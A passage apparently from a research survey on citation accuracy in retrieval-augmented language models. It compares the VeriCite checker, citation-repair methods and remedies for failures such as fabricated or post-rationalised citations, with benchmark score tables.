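| Llama-3-8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
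| GLM-4-9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

The checker seems to produce nearly all of VeriCite's gain. On ASQA, Llama-3-8B scored 69.5 with a plain prompt and 77.7 with VeriCite, but only 68.9 when Qian and colleagues removed the checks and kept the other steps. The gain also depends on the quality of the checker. On a sample of 200 questions, F1 was 80.1 with TRUE as the checker and 73.0 when Llama-3-8B checked its own output.

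TRUE is also the standard judge for the ALCE scores that the experiment uses, so the model may partly be learning what TRUE accepts rather than how to cite better. That can't be the whole explanation, because using the much larger DeepSeek-R1 as the checker worked almost as well, with an F1 of 79.2.

The method requires a lot of computation for a small device. With five passages, it can take 12 calls to the language model instead of one, plus a check of every statement. The checker, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters, more than any model in the table. A smaller checker, such as the 770-million-parameter one from *MiniCheck*, would fit better on a laptop, but the experiment did not include it.

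Strict checking can also delete correct answers. "28 March 2004 [4]" should fail the check because its cited evidence is incomplete. The second stage may not recover the missing evidence, since passage [2] alone can't answer a question about a coup. This may be why Llama-3-8B's correctness on MuSiQue fell from 12.2 to 8.4.

Chaganti found a similar trade-off when repairing finished briefs:

| Repair | Supported claims | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
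|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Remove unsupported claims | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Rewrite weak claims | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reattach citations | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

All three repairs made the remaining claims much better supported, but the briefs then cited fewer of the right papers. Chaganti concludes that repair doesn't improve coverage, although the table shows small gains that may be due to chance. These briefs were short and used little text from each source, so the results are not directly comparable with those for longer excerpts. Showing more text raised support less than the repairs did, but left citation recall almost unchanged.

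### Which remedy fits which failure?

| Failure | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted citation | Enforce the format, or add citations by search afterwards | The new marker may point to the wrong passage |
| Incomplete evidence | Combine the model's citations with a search that uses the question | The software must decide how many passages to cite |
| Wrong passage | Replace markers by search, or use a separate checker | The checker may delete correct statements |
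| Claim goes beyond what the cited source supports | Show more of each source | Citations stay missing if the search missed a source |
| Fabricated passage number or quotation | Constrain the output, or compare it with the sources afterwards | A real passage may not support the claim |
| Response failure | Remove unsupported statements, or train on unanswerable questions | The model may still answer a different question |
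| Post-rationalised citation | None of the remedies above reliably prevents it | The citation looks correct |

When a model omits citations, worked examples in the prompt are worth trying before any of this, because they only take up some input space. Van Dort and Heuss's method of strengthening the internal parts that produce citations also restores missing markers, but it requires changing how the model runs.

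Training on unanswerable questions has not fully stopped the Pleias models from responding when they should decline. When asked who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife is, with sources that describe him but don't mention her, they still tend to give a general biography instead of declining to name her.

Search-based repair can make post-rationalised citations more common, because it attaches any passage that agrees with the answer, even when the model answered from memory. Of the signals in Citention, one of the attention scores comes closest to addressing this, because its weights are trained to predict how much removing a passage would change the answer. However, Buchmann and Gurevych tested whether the score finds supporting passages, not whether the model used them. The more direct approach is to train on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question. Xu, Zhao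 and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, but it undid only part of the harm from ordinary distillation.
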